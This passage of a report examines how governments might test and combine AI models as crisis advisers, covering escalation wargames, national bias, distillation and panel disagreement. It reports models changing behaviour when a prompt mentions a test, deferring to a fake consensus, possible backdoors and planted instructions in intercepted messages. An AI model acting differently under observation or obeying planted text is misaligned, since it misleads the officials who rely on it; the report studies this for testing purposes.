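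League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result with looser rules. Their AI players, Red and Blue, had nuclear weapons and an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and could make any move. They found ways to avoid war, even after Red received additional tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when Red was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that objectives may matter more than the models' dispositions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had blamed the models' training text, which in their view contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about defusing a crisis. League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs of three games cannot settle the question.

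Under either explanation, a government's test has to include the wording that its officials will use in prompts. If the objective drives the escalation, an official who writes "our aim is to secure the border on our terms" may get more forceful advice than one who writes "our aim is to keep the country safe".

Panda and Reddie also object that wargames played by models provide evidence about models, not about how people behave in a crisis. This is a strong objection to using such games to predict a war, but it matters less here because the government wants to know how the model behaves. It still matters for the comparison with humans, because League and Dawson note that wargames push human players towards action as well. Experts may be more forceful in a game than they would be in office.

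The hardest objection to such a test is that there is no agreed standard for how much escalation is too much. A nuclear threat that would be reckless in one crisis may prevent a war in another. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended nuclear options in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. They do not call this a bias, since the two countries have different military positions and some states do threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. They have no expert answers to compare with the models' responses and recommend collecting them.

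### A test to run before use

The test should use the whole system that officials will work with, including its standing instructions, documents and temperature setting. The prompt should not mention a test, since Chupilkin's extra sentence lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's average willingness to start a war from 27 to almost zero. A model may still guess that it is being tested, so a mild result is weaker evidence than a forceful one. About a dozen scenarios would be a reasonable start, including some where most experts would use force and some where most would not.

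Repeating each prompt makes rare recommendations easier to detect. If an adviser recommends a first strike in 10% of its answers, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the recommendation won't appear in five runs, but only a 4% chance that it won't appear in thirty.

**Reordering the options** can show whether a model's answer depends on their order. In the benchmark, it made little difference to the escalation answers, but on arms control questions, which had two options, Llama chose whichever came second 65% of the time. An official who always lists "do not mobilise" last could unknowingly steer the advice.

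**Testers can swap the states** to see whether a model's advice depends on which country it plays. In a small, informal test described in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play both sides of the same crisis. As the United States it struck China in 10 of 12 runs, and as China it never struck the United States. Some difference may be justified with real countries. For example, a quarter of the benchmark's responses for China cited the country's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Testers can rule out such reasons by using invented countries with identical facts, which should get identical advice. They can then use real names in a separate run and have experts judge whether any difference is justified.

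The tests should vary the prompt's framing, including the objective, the deadline, the adviser's role and any dramatic language. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by eight percentage points but barely changed the rates of most other models. The language of the prompt may matter too. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

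For comparison, human experts should get the same file and options as the models and answer separately, before seeing any model's advice. They should also answer some of the reframed versions, because a deadline, for example, may be a good reason for a sensible person to change their recommendation.

Evaluators can also test the models on cases where the right answer can be calculated. They can put the assumptions from the earlier border-case calculation into the case file, including that mobilising will not affect the chance of attack, and then raise the stated chance step by step. If the harm avoided is twenty times the cost of mobilising, a sound adviser should start recommending mobilisation at 5%. An adviser that waits until 20% is acting as if the harm were only five times the cost. Some versions of the test should place the figures in ordinary staff papers, because a model may calculate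 correctly when given an obvious sum but still show a bias when the same figures appear in prose.

### The border case tested

Suppose the government tests three advisers on the border file, with 30 runs of each version. The invented results below show how many runs recommended mobilising.

| Version of the file | Should the advice change? | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Adviser 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
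| Original | – | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Options in reverse order | No | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sides swapped, invented names | No | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "The nation's survival is at stake" added | No, as the facts are the same | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Decision due within 48 hours | Perhaps | 12 | 2 | 3 |

Advisers 2 and 3 pass every consistency test, and all three advisers agree closely on the original file. A leader who ran no further tests would probably drop adviser 1 and trust the other two.

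Now suppose that 20 experts read the original file and eight of them (40%) recommend mobilising, compared with 7% of the models' runs. With only 20 experts, the 95% interval is wide, from about 22% to 61%, but still well above the models' figure. In the step-by-step version, where mobilising becomes worthwhile at a 5% chance of attack, all three advisers wait until the chance reaches 20% or more. Together, these results are good evidence of a shared reluctance to mobilise, which comparing the models with each other had not revealed. The experts' answers alone would be weaker evidence, because the experts might simply be more hawkish than the leader.

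A safer response to the models' tendency to escalate is to stop asking them whether to mobilise. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that the government could easily reword the prompt until the models recommend mobilising as often as the experts do, but this would only make them imitate the experts on that one file. The models can still estimate the chance of an attack, and the government can check the accuracy of those estimates on past cases. The leader can then decide whether the risk of attack justifies the consequences of mobilising.

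## Adding a model built in a rival country

If a government's usual models all share a bias, comparing their answers with those of a model built in another country might reveal it. An American or European government could add a Chinese model such as DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen to its panel, and China's government could add Claude or GPT. Suppose that in the border case, a company in the neighbouring country has released a capable model.

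One reason to consult a rival country's model is that it may avoid a mistake that the home models share. Its developers probably used more text in their own language, and they worked under different political rules. Beijing, for example, requires Chinese models to reflect "socialist core values". The developers also have no contracts with the leader's government to protect, so they have less reason to please it. Another reason is that the model might describe the dispute as the neighbour's government sees it, including grievances that home analysts play down.

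Both arguments assume that a model's country of origin shapes its answers. Nearly all the research on this compares Chinese models with American ones.

### Chinese models and American values

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. In the first, respondents rate how well 36 moral statements describe them. In the second, they rate how justifiable 19 actions are, such as divorce and the death penalty. Each model answered every version of the questionnaires 20 times, and the researchers compared its average answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. All 20 models answered both questionnaires more like the American people than the Chinese people.

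A model's origin made little difference. On the second questionnaire, the models' answers were closer to those of American respondents than to those of Chinese respondents, by 0.30 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. That gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the first questionnaire, origin had no detectable effect. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, also reduced the gap only slightly.

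Most of the gap came from a few subjects. Like the Americans, the models gave high ratings to statements about caring for others, and they rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did. The second questionnaire comes from a larger survey that also covers security and political regimes, but Haslett and colleagues left those questions out because some of them had no Chinese answers for comparison. Their study is therefore good evidence that the models share a moral outlook, but weak evidence about how they would judge a military dispute.

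### Taking the developer's side

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, directly tested how models judge disputes between countries. They compared seven small open models, four Chinese and three Western, before and after post-training. In a typical scenario, one country's military aircraft enters another's airspace and the second country shoots it down. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. The researchers also reversed the order of the countries. They based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models usually named different countries for the two questions, as they would if they had a real preference.

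The scores below are log-odds. Zero is neutral, a positive score favours China, and +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

| Chinese model | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, giving reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu, now Z.ai) | −1.47 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
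| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.38 |

Six of the seven models moved towards their developer's side in post-training. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight. A test that also used the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence (*p* = 0.032).

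Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, though by very different margins depending on the other country. It strongly preferred China to Japan (about +4.4) and the United States (about +4.3), but only mildly to Indonesia (+0.8). Yi preferred China to the United States but preferred most other countries to China. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible cut its score on one version of the question from +3.09 to +1.37.

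The last column is closest to how a leader would use an adviser, because in that column the models explained their reasoning before choosing. Qwen's preference shrank to odds of about 2 to 1, while GLM's answers turned sharply against China. So a quick multiple-choice test could mislead a government about the slant of a model's written assessment. The models were much smaller than the ones a government would use, and the scenarios deliberately left out Taiwan, Hong Kong and other subjects on which Chinese developers probably intervene most.

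### How both findings can hold

The two studies measured different things. A Chinese model can answer questions about divorce as Americans typically do and still favor China in a dispute over an aircraft.

Training is a plausible explanation. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the American values come partly from training text, since about half of the text on the web is in English, and partly from post-training methods that reward harmless answers. Developers in both countries use these methods. A Chinese developer could use the same general approach and add its own treatment of China, on purpose or as a side effect. But Haslett and colleagues tested only finished models, so their explanation is a guess. Bladon and Bent could not tell which part of post-training produced the shift.

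A larger version of Qwen 2.5 did not favour China in Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues' *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025). They gave four models a neutral description of a historical event and two countries' accounts of it, then asked which account was correct. In three runs on each of 14 events involving the United States and China, Qwen chose the American account in 31% of its answers and the Chinese one in 21%, a difference of only four answers out of 42. Its most common answer was that both were equally correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time.

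Two Chinese models can also differ more from each other than from American ones. In the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, ERNIE recommended nuclear options in a crisis least often of all the models and GLM most often, and both are Chinese. A government that wants a different perspective therefore has to test the particular model.

### The language of the prompt

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The researchers turned 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into general questions without names or places, and asked both models each question in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. GPT-4o then marked the answers that contained Chinese state propaganda.

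| Language of the question | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese, used in mainland China | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| English | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The language of the questions affected the propaganda rates more than the choice of model did. On geopolitical questions in Simplified Chinese, the rates rose to 23% for DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for o3-mini-high. DeepSeek-R1 framed the United States negatively in 5% of its Simplified Chinese answers, and o3-mini-high did so in none. The researchers work in Taiwan, and another group might define propaganda differently. An OpenAI model did most of the scoring, and one person checked samples.

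In Bladon and Bent's test, Chinese prompts moved five of the seven finished models towards China, but Qwen moved the other way, from +2.91 to +1.92. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, found that a model's origin mattered more on disputed subjects than on factual ones. They asked about four East Asian disputes in four languages. A Korean model usually backed Korea whatever the language, a Chinese model backed China less consistently, and a Japanese model had no clear preference. On factual questions, the answers mostly followed the language of the prompt. But those questions asked about "your country", so a model that took this to mean Japan when asked in Japanese was arguably interpreting the question sensibly.

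An official who asks a Chinese model only in English may miss much of what makes it different. It is better to give every model the border file in both languages, using a human translator, because a model's translation could add its own slant. If the home model's assessment changes with the language, the government has found a weakness in it without using any foreign software. But an answer in Chinese is no more likely to be right because it sounds more official.

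### Chinese models that may have learned from American ones

The case for adding a rival's model is weaker if that model learned from the home models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI had already accused Chinese companies of this before the US signals intelligence agency NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI did so in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the three agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They also say that Z.ai used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its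 models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Later that month OpenAI made a new accusation against Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

DeepSeek has denied part of this. While its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 was under review, it told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It accepted that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-generated text. Such text could also explain the anecdotes, mentioned by Haslett and colleagues, of a DeepSeek model identifying itself as GPT-4.

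The accusers have interests of their own. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions against China, and Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that American developers also face accusations of taking other people's data. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the disclosures do not show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole, even if every allegation is true.

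The effect on independence depends on what the companies copied. Most of the alleged targets are skills such as coding and mathematics. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that Anthropic also says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. If DeepSeek used those grades in post-training, its model could have picked up Claude's standards for a good assessment. DeepSeek allegedly also collected censorship-safe rewrites of politically sensitive questions. If both claims are true, its model could resemble Claude on most subjects and differ mainly where Chinese censorship applies.

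In the earlier example of two independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time, the answers they agree on are right 94% of the time. If the rival's model instead reproduces the home model's answer on one question in four and is otherwise independent, the figure falls to 89%.

American countermeasures against copying, however, could make a rival model's errors less correlated with the home model's, but only by making the rival model less accurate. Help Net Security reports that the agencies advise developers to send suspected copiers to weaker models and, in confirmed cases, to alter the answers without telling them. A model trained on those answers would make mistakes that the original does not.

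Without settling who copied whom, a government can test the two models on its own past questions and count how often both get the same question wrong, as it would with any other pair.

### Running a foreign model safely

If the neighbour's company offers its model only as an online service, every prompt goes to servers that the neighbour's government may be able to read. Leaving out secret material helps, but the question itself can reveal what the leader is worried about. The model's assessment of the build-up would also rest on public information alone, so if it differed from the home models' assessments, the missing evidence might be the reason.

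An online service also makes it harder to know which model is answering. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that some of the campaigns silently rerouted customers' requests to Claude. This is weak evidence, because it is an aggregator's summary of another outlet's article. If the report is right, a government that asks a Chinese model for a second opinion could get its answer from Claude, an American model, without knowing it.

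Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, or trained parameters, for anyone to download. A government can run these models on a machine with no network connection, so the developer never sees the prompts. The model also doesn't change, so earlier test results stay valid. Bladon and Bent ran each of their small models on a single graphics card, but the strongest open models need far more hardware.

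Isolating the model does not change its answers. A backdoor is part of the weights, so it comes with the download. The neighbour's staff can also run the same weights and find out which troop movements the model dismisses as an exercise.

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, reported that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. If an AI adviser reads intercepted messages, the neighbour could plant such an instruction in one of them. The models the center tested are now old, and it belongs to a government that competes with China.

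A model may behave suspiciously even if nobody planted the behaviour. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code in about 19% of its answers to ordinary requests, and in about 27% when the prompt said that the code was for industrial systems in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this could be an unintended effect of training. Whether planted or not, a slant that appears only when the prompt names certain places is harmful to a leader relying on the answer. Comparing answers with real and invented country names, as in the test before use, can reveal such a slant. Labels such as "Country A" are safer than invented names, because Qwen favoured the fictional Zhaodong over the fictional Bretherland.

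### A vote, a source of hypotheses or a simulation

There is little evidence for giving the rival's model a vote. The studies of national bias did not score forecasts against actual events. In Mantic's forecasting test, the best team of five did not include Kimi K2.5, the only Chinese candidate. The model could still qualify for a vote by improving the panel's accuracy on the government's past questions, but accuracy on other subjects is weak evidence of accuracy on disputes that involve its own country.

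In those disputes, the leader should give more weight to the neighbour's model when it predicts an attack than when it predicts none. Suppose the chance of attack is 15% before the leader consults a model, and an unbiased model is right 80% of the time whether or not an attack is coming. If it predicts an attack, the chance rises to 41%, and if it predicts none, the chance falls to 4%. Now suppose the neighbour's model is biased against predicting attacks by its own country. It predicts an attack in only half of the cases where one is coming, and in 10% of the cases where none is. If this model predicts an attack, the chance rises to 47%, but if it predicts none, the chance falls only to 9%. A leader who mobilises when the chance is above 5% could therefore stand down if the unbiased model predicted no attack, but not if the neighbour's model did.

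The evidence best supports using the model as a source of **hypotheses**, which is a much less demanding task. Officials can request possible explanations for the build-up, and the evidence that would distinguish them, without asking for a probability. One useful suggestion may justify the effort, and a slanted one mainly wastes analysts' time, provided that they check it and keep considering explanations the model left out. The differences produced by post-training make new suggestions plausible, though none of these studies measured how many were useful.

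A foreign model may be unnecessary for simulating the rival's view. When Salnikov and colleagues told their four models to answer as a "Chinese patriot", all four, including the two American models and a Russian one, chose the Chinese account in 93% to 100% of their answers on the same 14 events. But the models only had to recognize Beijing's position in accounts already written, which is much easier than predicting its next move. When the researchers named the countries and swapped the labels on the two accounts, the rates for three of the models fell to between 40% and 71%. In Haslett and colleagues' surveys, a Chinese persona barely changed the models' values. A model playing the neighbour's leader may therefore repeat official arguments without weighing risks as that leader would.

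The neighbour's own model is more useful for a narrower simulation. If the neighbour's officials consult it, the leader can get some idea of the advice they are receiving by asking it, in their language, how they should respond to a mobilisation. If the answer is to strike first, the leader needs to know that before mobilising. This works only if the leader's intelligence service can find out which model and version the officials use.

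## Collecting separate answers and interpreting disagreement

Once a government has chosen its advisers, it has to collect their answers separately. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which language models answered questions correctly alone but got the same questions wrong after seeing a simulated consensus of other models. Officials should also decide beforehand what they will do if the advisers disagree, or they may dismiss the adviser whose answer is inconvenient.

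### Asking the question

A neutral question gives no hint of the answer anyone hopes for. "Is the build-up just an exercise?" invites a reassuring answer, and "How should we respond to the threat on our border?" assumes there is a threat. In the border case, an official could ask, "What is the probability that at least 1,000 of the neighbour's soldiers will cross the border by 30 June, if we do not mobilise?" Because the question includes a number and a date, everyone can agree afterwards on whether the event happened. The official could then ask the same question assuming the country does mobilise.

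Each adviser should get the question in a new session, with no memory of earlier conversations and no access to the other advisers' answers. Each should give the evidence for and against an attack, then a probability, then the piece of evidence that matters most to that estimate. Someone should save the complete answers before anyone compares or discusses them, because nobody can recover the separate judgements later.

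Asking an adviser the same question several times shows how much its answer depends on chance, and the amount varies a lot between tasks. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made each of 6,075 forecasts three times. About 96% of the variance in its answers came from differences between the cases and about 4% from the repetitions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that differences between tasks explained 59% to 95% of the variance in scores on a programming test, depending on the model.

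Five runs per adviser are a reasonable start, with more if the answers vary widely. In a simulation by Ding, stopping as soon as a model's answers had settled cut the number of runs by 60% without increasing the error rate. Some of the runs should reword the question without changing its meaning. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats wording as a separate source of random variation that can be reduced by averaging over several wordings.

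### The same evidence or different evidence

The official also has to decide whether every adviser reads the whole file. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, argue for giving each adviser some evidence the others lack. They had three copies of GPT-5.4-mini forecast 375 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, with up to 30 documents per question. All three copies received the half of the documents a keyword search ranked most relevant. The researchers split the other half among the copies without overlap. The copies forecast alone, then read each other's forecasts and reasons and forecast again.

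| Set-up | Brier score (lower is better) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One model with all the documents | 0.201 | 66.7% |
| Divided evidence, before any exchange | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Divided evidence, after exchanging forecasts and reasons | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Divided evidence, after exchanging forecasts only | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| Same evidence for all, after exchanging forecasts and reasons | 0.193 | 75.7% |

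They argue that the evidence should be divided because shared documents produce shared errors. Suppose that a fraction *s* of each adviser's error comes from the shared documents and the rest from its private ones, and that these parts are independent and equally variable. The correlation between two advisers' errors is then *s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²), which is 0.5 if half of the evidence is shared and 0.84 if 70% is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that documents about the same question overlap, so real errors will not separate neatly into shared and private parts.

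The experiment gives only weak support for dividing the evidence. Giving everyone the same documents worsened the Brier score from 0.178 to 0.193, but much of that gap could be luck, because three runs of the divided version averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009. Exchanging reasons made a larger difference. A forecast of 30% shared without reasons doesn't show which document produced it. A further round of discussion worsened the Brier score to 0.196.

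The exchange also cut the variance between the copies' forecasts by over 90% when they had the same evidence, and by 73% when the evidence was divided between them. Close agreement after a discussion is therefore a poor guide to how much the advisers agreed before it.

In the border case, it is better to give every adviser the same file at first. Any difference between their forecasts then comes from the models or from chance. If their files differed, the evidence could also be a cause.

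Officials can then repeat the question in new sessions, leaving out one source at a time. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of attack at 12% with the whole file, but at 40% without an intercepted message that the troops will go home on Friday. The lower estimate then depends largely on one message that the neighbour could have planted, so analysts know to check that message first.

Li and colleagues also gave more weight to forecasts close to 0% or 100%, which improved their results. This weighting would be risky in the border case, because a forged message could produce the panel's most confident forecast.

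### Separating the models' disagreement from chance

Suppose three advisers each answer the border question four times, with the following chances of an attack:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average | Variance of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | 10% | 14% | 10% | 14% | 12% | 4 |
| Adviser 2 | 20% | 28% | 22% | 26% | 24% | 10 |
| Adviser 3 | 30% | 42% | 34% | 38% | 36% | 20 |

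The variance of all twelve forecasts is the average variance within each adviser's forecasts plus the variance between the advisers' averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same identity, the law of total variance, to separate variation between test questions from variation between repeated answers. Here the variance within advisers is (4 + 10 + 20) / 3, or 11.3. The overall average is 24%, so the variance between advisers is (12² + 0² + 12²) / 3, or 96. The total is 107.3, and about 89% of it comes from differences between the advisers.

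Asking each adviser a hundred times would make the averages more precise, but it would not bring 12% and 36% closer together. If most of the variance had been within advisers, the apparent disagreement might have come from asking too few times.

Some of the disagreement between models may reflect their general tendencies. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that models from different providers gave the same company calls on qualities such as integrity. On average, differences between the calls accounted for only 34.4% of the variance. Some models consistently scored higher than others, which accounted for another 33.4%, and differences specific to a model and a call accounted for the remaining 32.2%.

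The advisers' answers to the government's past questions can show which kind of difference it is looking at. If adviser 3 usually gives probabilities ten points higher than adviser 2, a 12-point gap is normal. If the two usually agree, something in this file caused the gap. An adviser that usually gives higher probabilities than the others may still be right, so officials should check its past accuracy before adjusting its figures.

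Whether the disagreement matters depends on the decision. The leader who puts the harm avoided at twenty times the cost has a threshold of 5%. All three advisers' estimates are above it, so this leader does not need to know which adviser is right. For the leader with a threshold of 20%, adviser 1's estimate supports a different decision from the other two.

### Good panels often split

Sasahara and colleagues show that a divided panel is normal even when every adviser is competent and independent, though leaders may take it as a sign that something has gone wrong. The researchers define a split as a vote with at least two advisers on each side, because a vote with only one dissenter could reflect that adviser's mistake.

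With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, all 20 are right in 0.9²⁰ = 12.2% of cases, and exactly 19 are right in 20 × 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1 = 27.0%. In the remaining 61% or so, there are at least two advisers on each side, even though the majority is right in more than 99.999% of all cases. In the earlier panel of five independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time, the vote is 3–2 in 26% of cases and unanimous in only about a third.

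Adding advisers makes both a correct majority and a split more likely. Let *p* be each adviser's chance of being right and *q* its chance of being wrong. As the number of advisers *k* grows, the chance of avoiding a split shrinks roughly like *p*ᵏ, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly like (2√(*pq*))ᵏ. These shrink at the same rate when *p* = 4*q*, which means each adviser is right 80% of the time. Below that accuracy, a large enough panel will split more often than its majority is right. This first happens with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and with six at 60%. These panel sizes have no special meaning for the decision, since more independent advisers still improve the majority. But because splits can be this common even as the majority improves, it would be misleading to treat every split as a failure.

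The size of the majority still affects how likely it is to be right. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote. Under these assumptions, only the margin matters, because opposing votes cancel out. An 8–6 vote is therefore only as strong as the agreement of two advisers, with odds of (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, that the majority is right.

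The 84.5% is an average over both possible verdicts, and if attacks are rare, it can be far too high for a verdict that one is coming. If the chance of attack is 15% before the vote, an 8–6 vote that an attack is coming raises it only to 49%, while the same margin the other way lowers it to about 3%.

**Too few splits** can also be a warning. Independent advisers should disagree at a predictable rate, so a panel that disagrees much less often may be making shared errors. In the earlier example, where a common cause misled all five advisers in 10% of cases, only about 9% of votes would be 3–2, compared with 26% for independent advisers. An official who knows the advisers' accuracy from older questions could notice this before learning the outcomes of recent ones.

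But easy questions can have the same effect. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time on every question split on 95% of questions. If their accuracy is instead 51% on half of the questions and 89% on the other half, the average is still 70%, but they split on only 73%. Some kinds of correlation increase splits. The split rate is therefore a reason to examine the panel's past errors, but it doesn't measure independence by itself. Sasahara and colleagues have not tested the method on real models.

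### Whether disagreement warns of a mistake

On questions with known answers, disagreement between models is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on ten tasks that required long answers. It measured how similar a model's answers were to each other and to the other models' answers. When a model kept giving nearly the same answer, the other models disagreed with it more if the answer was wrong. Combining this disagreement with the model's own consistency made it easier to identify answers the model should have withheld.

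*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested a method that needs less computation, in which a second model reads the first model's answer and a program measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the answer's words. In 12 of 15 pairs of models, this measure predicted errors on a large set of exam questions better than the first model's own uncertainty did. The paper suggests sending answers with high disagreement to a stronger model.

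Forecasts are harder to test this way, because advisers may disagree most about events that nobody can predict well. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) examined 928 forecasts of how the prices of 232 assets, mostly shares, would change over about three months. Each forecast was the average of predictions from seven AI advisers with different approaches to investment. The paper divided the forecasts into four equal groups by how much the advisers disagreed. The average error rose from 10.31 percentage points in the group with the least disagreement to 21.05 in the group with the most.

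The error of a forecast that prices would not change also rose with disagreement, from 9.89 to 21.15 points, almost identically to the advisers' error. The advisers disagreed more about assets whose prices moved more, and those were harder for any method to forecast. Disagreement therefore indicated where large errors were likely, but not where the advisers did worse than the no-change forecast.

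Choosing the assets with the least disagreement reduced the average error to 10.31 points, but choosing those with the steadiest past prices reduced it further, to 7.97. This advantage almost disappeared when Ramdowar left out the first of his four batches of forecasts.

Agreement about the direction of the price change also gave a misleading result, because the result depended on how the forecasts were combined. When at least six of the seven advisers agreed on a direction, the average forecast had the right sign 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. But when Ramdowar used the most common direction instead of the sign of the average, the panels with less agreement were right 54% of the time and the advantage of agreement disappeared. A government should choose how to combine forecasts before it tests whether agreement predicts accuracy.

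All seven advisers used versions of Google's Gemini with different instructions, so the study provides little evidence about disagreement between models from different developers. The advisers also forecast poorly overall, with an average error of 15.15 points, compared with 14.99 for predicting no change. Ramdowar founded the company that develops the platform he studied and has a commercial interest in it, although these results do little to promote it.

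In the border case, the simple alternative to the panel's forecast is the historical rate of attacks after similar build-ups. If that rate is 5%, officials can forecast 5% for every past question and compare the accuracy of those forecasts with the panel's. If both are less accurate when the advisers disagree, disagreement is a sign that the question is hard. The leader should then be less certain, but dropping an adviser would not help.

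**Interpreting intentions** is a different problem, because several explanations may be defensible and officials may never learn which was right. The closest study comes from psychotherapy. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models from ten families to interpret each of 15 invented patients 30 times, which gave 7,082 usable texts. They measured variety with a formula that counts identical texts as one and completely dissimilar texts separately. By this measure, the 16 models together produced an average of only 1.69 distinct interpretations per patient.

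Sixteen answers from a single model counted as 1.43 interpretations, so the other 15 models added about a quarter of an interpretation. The true gain may be somewhat larger, because the single model's prompts listed the schools of therapy in different orders, which probably made its answers more varied. The totals are also low partly because all the texts discussed the same patient in the same format. An important difference, such as whether to suspect abuse, might barely change the similarity score of an 800-word text. Officials should therefore compare what the advisers conclude about the neighbour's intentions rather than how similar their memos sound.

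More surprisingly, the models did not disagree more about the patients that a psychotherapist had written to allow several interpretations. These patients averaged 1.675 distinct interpretations, compared with 1.695 for the largest other group. Nobody had checked the labels independently, so Vega-Barbas and colleagues could not tell whether the measure missed real ambiguity or the patients were less ambiguous than intended. Still, agreement among the advisers is weak evidence that the neighbour's behaviour has only one plausible explanation.

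Which model stood out also depended on the other models in the panel. GPT-4o was the most unusual model in 67% of runs in an earlier panel of three, but in only 20% of runs in the panel of 16. An official who calls one model "the outlier" should therefore name the models it was compared with.

Consensus is also an unreliable sign that an answer is right. Ding collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions from 53 people who ran OpenAI models with their own prompts. The rank correlation between how consistently a model answered and whether its most common answer was right was only 0.20 to 0.59. On 28% of the science questions put to GPT-4.1, everyone who tried the question (about two or three people) got a confident wrong answer.

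Rewording a question or having a different official ask it therefore does not reliably expose a model's mistake. In a smaller comparison, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of 46 science questions wrong, although some of those questions may have faulty answer keys.

### What a split or a consensus should trigger

Officials should agree on the following responses before they see any forecasts.

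| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| One adviser's runs fall on both sides of the leader's threshold. | Check the question for ambiguity, run it more often and report the range. |
| The advisers disagree, but all are on the same side of the threshold. | Report the range. There is no need to settle the disagreement before deciding. |
| The advisers' averages fall on both sides of the threshold. | Compare their reasons, find the claim that divides them and send it to analysts. |
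| One adviser gives a specific warning that the others do not mention. | Show the leader the warning, even if the majority outvotes it, and check the evidence for it. |
| All the advisers agree. | Look for a source or assumption they all rely on, repeat the question without it and ask people who have not seen the answers. |

The rule about warnings follows Sasahara and colleagues, who recommend keeping a minority's warning of a serious risk visible even when a system presents a single combined answer. If four advisers put the chance of attack at 4% and a fifth puts it at 50% because field hospitals have appeared near the border, the average is about 13%. A leader who saw only the average would not learn about the hospitals, which an analyst could look for in satellite images within hours.

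Disagreement does not always justify waiting. If the leader must decide before analysts can settle the disputed claim, he or she should use the available forecasts and weigh the downsides of mobilising now against the harm of mobilising too late. If the neighbour is preparing to attack, a long search for agreement also gives it more time.

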